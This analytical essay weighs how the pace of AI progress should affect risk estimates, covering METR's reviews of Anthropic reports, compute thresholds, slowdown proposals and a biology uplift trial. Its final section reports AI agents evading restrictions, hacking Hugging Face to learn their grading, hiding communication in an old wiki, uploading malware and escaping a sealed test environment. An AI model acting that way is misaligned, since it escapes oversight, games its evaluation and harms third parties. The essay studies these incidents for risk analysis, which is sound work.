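A sceptical commenter in the same thread points out that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR found in its 2025 trial. That is a good reason to distrust the twofold gain reported in the survey, but the saturated test still provides no evidence of safety, so the risk remains unknown.

Assessors can build harder tests, but this takes time. If a new test takes six months to develop and ability doubles every four months, the models will be 2.8 times as capable by the time it is ready. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their November update that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

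### METR's review of the February report

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR accepted this conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

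This kind of evidence becomes available only after a company has released the model. The evidence on Opus 4.6 was reassuring, but it came too late to inform the decision to release that model, and by May it was of little use for assessing newer ones.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and recommended more indicators that would reveal a change early. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers of the public report therefore couldn't check whether the pace had changed.

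METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's argument didn't account for a substantial acceleration before full automation. If AI reduces the time for half of all research work to almost nothing and doesn't help with the rest, research goes about twice as fast, even though AI can't replace the staff. An assessor who asks only whether AI can replace them will answer "no" and miss the change. If models improve twice as fast as a result, a fourfold margin that would have lasted 14 months lasts seven. So if Anthropic underestimates the pace of research, its assessments of hacking or biological weapons will also go out of date sooner than it expects.

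### Why fixed compute thresholds erode

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can check a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. But the threshold stays fixed while algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, which is about the middle of the published estimates, an ability that originally took 10^25 operations to train would take about a ninth as many two years later.

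| Years after the starting date | Operations for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

A developer limited to 10^24 operations starts at a tenth of the threshold and reaches the ability originally associated with it after 2.1 years. At MIRI's catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year, the developer would get there in seven to ten months. The threshold also counts only the compute used in training, so it doesn't reflect gains from longer reasoning when the model answers.

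The erosion mainly concerns smaller developers. Frontier training runs now use far more compute than the threshold (about 50 times as much for xAI's Grok 4), so the law still covers the models most likely to have new dangerous abilities. It can miss later models that reach those abilities with less compute.

One reply is that small training runs benefit less from better methods, because some innovations save a larger share of compute at larger scales. Suppose two years of progress yield a ninefold saving for a run of 10^25 operations, but the saving halves with every tenfold reduction in scale. A run of 10^24 operations then gets only a 4.5-fold saving, so its model is still less capable than one trained with 10^25 operations two years earlier. Developers would need about 1.9 × 10^24 operations to match that earlier model, compared with 1.1 × 10^24 if the saving were ninefold at every scale.

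This slows the erosion but doesn't stop it. The reply is also weaker for distillation, which lets a small developer benefit from compute someone else paid for.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, recommends comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text that was not in their training data. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. On OpenAI's main dataset, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 45%. A better algorithm lowers the score even if compute stays the same.

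But perplexity leaves out most of what developers do after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close together, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. If a regulator had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it might not have covered GPT-5.2. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so even a perfect measurement wouldn't determine where to set the limit.

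### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can meet it in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" the pace to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline.

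For the second route, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

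METR's central estimates are that the pace is 1.9 times the old one and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, which comes close to meeting these conditions. Cotra judged on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. For models up to 15 July, METR thought this plausible, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then.

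Anthropic changed its public position in documents for investors within a week. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened. According to Zinner's quotations, Anthropic also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

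The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, still said that Anthropic didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a passage that Zinner quotes, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed "a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based that determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

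The two documents are compatible, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the whole company. The policy also avoids a delay by allowing expectations to count. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year, the pace doubles, and each score is uncertain by 4 points either way. It takes more than three months for the faster pace to lift a score more than 4 points above the old trend, and researchers did the work behind that score even earlier. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators.

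But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models, among other material. The filing doesn't name the future models or give the expected size of the acceleration or its date. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

A prospectus also has a different purpose from a safety report. Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could raise up to $64.4 billion for itself and existing shareholders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and companies have a legal incentive to disclose risks before investors buy shares. The determination is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic took the acceleration seriously, but not an independent measurement of a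 doubling.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical development activity and uses AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems. The policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, and stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards. The policy lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering further changes to preserve human control, and did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

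### How to keep an assessment current

Regular reviews are the simplest remedy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, though thezvi regards the policy as a plan the company can change at any time. Each report describes the situation about a month before its publication, so its information is four to seven months old by the time the next one appears. The table shows the margin a report needs to stay valid that long.

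| Time between reports | Margin if ability doubles every 7 months | Margin if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 9.5 times |

With a fourfold margin, assessing risk every six months is reasonable even at the faster rate, but once a year is too seldom. However, a fixed schedule doesn't adjust when progress speeds up, and an outside review can add months before the public learns of an error.

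Capability triggers adjust to the pace of progress. A developer might, for example, have to repeat an assessment whenever effective compute has risen fourfold. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a new assessment is due about every six months. If the pace doubles, one is due about every three months. But it is hard to find a measure that works as a trigger, because benchmarks saturate and perplexity doesn't capture the effects of post-training. A new model can also overshoot the trigger. GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon without written reasoning was at least five times that of GPT-5.5, so a single release could have used up a fourfold margin on this measure.

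Assessors can prepare for such jumps by stating a margin in advance. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but didn't specify a distance. Anthropic went further in a 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. It argued that its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

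If an assessment states its scope, readers know when to stop relying on it. But assessors have to forecast the pace of progress to set that scope, so they should choose a margin that covers the fastest plausible rate. A report whose information has to last seven months needs a twofold margin if the doubling time is seven months, but a fivefold margin if it is three.

Outside evaluators with continuous access could notice a change between reports, but most access so far has been temporary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had a four-week assessment window. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic was much more thorough, but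 it lasted eleven weeks.

METR's criticism of the August risk report still reached the public months late, so access alone doesn't keep an assessment current. Anthropic has since committed to embedding evaluators in the company, and ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions. Embedded evaluators would be most useful if they could publish a warning as soon as they found that an assessment no longer held, without waiting for the company's next report.

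## How much weight the pace of progress deserves in a risk estimate

Faster progress can change a risk estimate in three ways. Dangerous capabilities arrive earlier, people have less time to build safeguards against them, and the estimate becomes less certain. Earlier arrival alone doesn't raise the total risk.

Suppose that passing through the next 30 points on a capability index carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the points. At 15 points a year, the risk reaches 5% after one year and 10% after two. At 30 points a year, it reaches 10% after one year and then stops rising. Doubling the pace therefore doubles the risk over the next twelve months but doesn't change the chance that the catastrophe ever happens. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish describing this effect on timing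 when he writes that the acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

Faster progress could lower the total risk. If attackers temporarily have better AI than defenders, and each year of this carries a 5% risk, getting through the period in one year instead of two roughly halves that risk. Faster progress raises the total risk mainly when people need time to prepare.

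### A race between a capability and its safeguards

Now suppose that a dangerous capability is 30 index points away and that the safeguards against it take 18 months to build. Then

unprotected months = 18 − 12 × 30 / (points per year), or zero if the result is negative

Suppose a capability is 30 points away on Anthropic's internal index and its safeguards will take 18 months, both invented figures. At 15 points a year, roughly the earlier rate on the index, the capability arrives after 24 months, six months after the safeguards. At 30 points a year, roughly the recent rate, it arrives after 12 months, six months before them. The safeguards are just in time at 20 points a year, only a third faster than the earlier rate. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so the safeguards could be ready anywhere from two weeks early to ten months late.

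If the two paces are equally likely, the capability arrives after 18 months on average, exactly when the safeguards are ready. But this average hides the six-month gap in protection at the faster pace. The six spare months at the slower pace don't offset that gap, so the expected unprotected time is half of six months, or three. Uncertainty about the pace can therefore raise the risk even if the average arrival date stays the same.

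If each unprotected month carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the safeguards remove the danger once they are in place, the risk is about 11% at the faster pace and zero at the slower one. The combined estimate is about 2% if the faster pace has a probability of 20%, about 6% if that probability is 50%, and about 9% if it is 80%.

Better AI could also help build the safeguards. Suppose that, at the faster pace, AI halves the time needed for research and programming, which make up 12 of the 18 months, while testing, hiring and negotiation still take the other six. The safeguards are then ready after 12 months, just in time. If AI can speed up only six of the 18 months of work, the safeguards take 15 months and are three months late. The table gives the expected number of unprotected months in each case.

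| Chance of the faster pace | No help from AI (18 months) | Some help (15 months) | More help (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

The last column is open to doubt because AI helps most with work that a program can check, and METR found models poor at designing new tests. Laws take even longer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

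Pace matters most when a capability and its safeguards would arrive at about the same time. For example, a capability might arrive in two years, or in one year if the pace of progress doubled. Safeguards that took six months would be ready in either case. Safeguards that took ten years would be eight years late at the slower pace and nine years late at the faster one, so doubling the pace would make a bad situation only somewhat worse.

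### The case for acting before proof

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

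Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make their models' goals more reliable. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers. On this view, a month of delay is more useful now than it was in 2023. In the example, at the faster pace, an extra year would turn a six-month shortfall into six months to spare.

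The estimate of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's personal judgement, and his company was preparing to sell shares. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of the sale, while others thought slowing down was far from enough. Whatever Amodei's motives, METR's November findings support his premise that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but not the botnet forecast, which concerns a particular ability and how companies contain it.

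Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, much bigger than the attack on Hugging Face. Her main concern is compounding, because she expects better models to speed researchers up further. If the faster pace in the example doubles again after six months, the capability arrives after nine months instead of 12, and the unprotected period grows from six months to nine. Estimates so far suggest that this feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, but they are too rough to rule out that it could.

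Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. If developers spend six months confirming the faster pace before they start on the safeguards, the unprotected period grows from six months to 12. If progress turns out to be slow, the same delay only uses up the six spare months. Starting at once is therefore worthwhile even if the faster pace is fairly unlikely, as long as six more months of exposure would be much worse than starting too early. At a probability of 20%, they would have to be at least four times as bad.

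This argument is strong for cheap preparations, such as better monitoring or more security staff. It is weaker for halting development, which also delays the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Slowing down can also delay defences. *AI is Not Normal Technology* warns against slowing defensive abilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones. In the example, AI help cuts the time developers need to build safeguards from 18 months to 12. If a slowdown took away that help, it would have to delay the capability by at least six months to avoid leaving them less prepared.

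### How much time a slowdown would buy

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*that would bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic would start with a voluntary 14 days. He believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

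Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long these rules would delay automation. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every improved model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of wide distributions, and the AI Futures Project's modelling had not predicted METR's findings. In the example, a two-month delay would shorten the unprotected period at the faster pace from six months to four.

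Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei, even if they agree on the present pace, because he expects the safeguards to take longer. He doesn't believe that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research. He thinks the slowdown must last many years, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. If the safeguards in the example took ten years, progress would have to fall to 3 points a year, a fifth of the earlier rate, for them to be ready in time.

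In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days, and he thinks the driver has to stop. The comparison fits if nobody can learn where the edge is. A slower driver benefits if the fog lifts in the meantime, and Amodei wants to use the extra time for research that would make the dangers easier to see, though 14 days is very little time for that.

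### Slow adoption and unreliable models

Kapoor and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan give less weight to how fast frontier AI advances. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of new methods from the products companies build with them, the decision to adopt those products, and their diffusion through society. Diffusion may require changes to companies, laws and social norms, and they argue that it is slow where safety is critical. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't establish whether a product based on it will be useful.

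On this view, AI brings benefits and harms when people use it. Suppose the dangerous capability in the example can do serious harm only after 24 months of adoption. The harm then begins after 36 months at the faster pace and 48 at the slower one. The safeguards are ready long before either date, so there is no unprotected period and the pace of frontier progress hardly matters. The slow rise in the share of US firms that use AI is consistent with this view.

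*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the underlying claim, that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, as a very weak one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the conclusion goes further than that claim, because effects that are gradual at first needn't stay gradual or resemble those of earlier technologies. Slow adoption also does less to limit misuse, since a criminal can start using an AI system right away even if a hospital may need years to approve it.

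Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models are too unreliable to trust with important work, and METR's results gave his view some support. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models.

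Reliability has since improved too. By May 2026 METR's estimate of the best 80% horizon was almost seven times as long, though METR had changed its tasks in between. Unreliability also doesn't make every use safer. An attacker can often try again after a failure, and a model is dangerous if it doesn't reliably stay within its instructions.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Good answers about biology may not much help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use ordinary internet sources, and half could also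 use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI thought less of the AI's help at the end of the trial than near the beginning.

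With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but is compatible with a moderate one.

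The success rate of a process with many steps can rise abruptly after a period of little change. If four steps each succeed half the time, the whole process succeeds 6% of the time. If better help raises each step's success rate to 80%, the whole process succeeds 41% of the time. The 2025 result therefore can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. That result also concerns novices, and trained biologists might benefit more or less than novices do.

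The trial mainly helps estimate how far models are from a dangerous capability. The models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so those scores can make the danger look closer than it is. If the distance in the example were 60 points instead of 30, the capability would arrive after 24 months even at the faster pace, and the safeguards would be ready. Misjudging the distance by a factor of two therefore matters as much as a doubling of the pace. Repeating the trial with newer models would reduce that error more than estimating the index's growth more precisely would.

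### The agent incidents of 2026

An attack in July tested both sides of this argument. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. METR estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Other agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or tried to upload malicious software to a code repository, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Claude also broke out of a supposedly sealed environment in one of Anthropic's security tests and reached the systems of three real companies, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*.

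These agents acted before any customer had adopted them for the purpose, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this, writing that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in areas such as hacking. The slow-adoption argument therefore needs an exception for agents that can do harm from inside a developer's own systems.

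The incidents are weaker evidence for slowing frontier AI development. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that frightened commentators accepted the industry's account of the agents' power. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. If so, slower progress would not have helped unless OpenAI had used those methods. But OpenAI's poor restrictions don't show that its agents are harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that existing controls won't be enough for more capable agents, so companies will need to invest in better ones.

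The attack also didn't make businesses noticeably more cautious. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, found security professionals who said that enthusiasm for AI agents hadn't fallen. Several worked for companies that sell security products, and enthusiasm doesn't always lead to adoption, but this is some evidence that minor incidents won't slow the spread of agents.

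Misuse by people does not clearly support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most cybercriminals use simple methods and that their main difficulty is making money from a break-in, so better hacking tools may not increase crime in proportion. Digital Trends cites a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude while developing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many but not all of their requests. The militants adopted the technology without waiting for institutional approval, but they did not succeed in developing the weapons.

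The pace of progress deserves more weight in an estimate of hacking risk than in one of biological risk. An AI agent can attack a computer network by itself, and developers can train that skill directly. A novice in a laboratory still has to do the physical work, and the only large trial found no clear benefit from AI in that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see the incidents as support for their view that AI becomes dangerous gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Amodei could accept this and still worry, because the pace determines how much time remains after such an incident. If it happens 15 points below the dangerous level, a year remains at 15 points a year, and six months at 30. Either is long enough to introduce controls that already exist, but safeguards that take 18 months to develop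 would be late in both cases unless someone had started on them before the incident.
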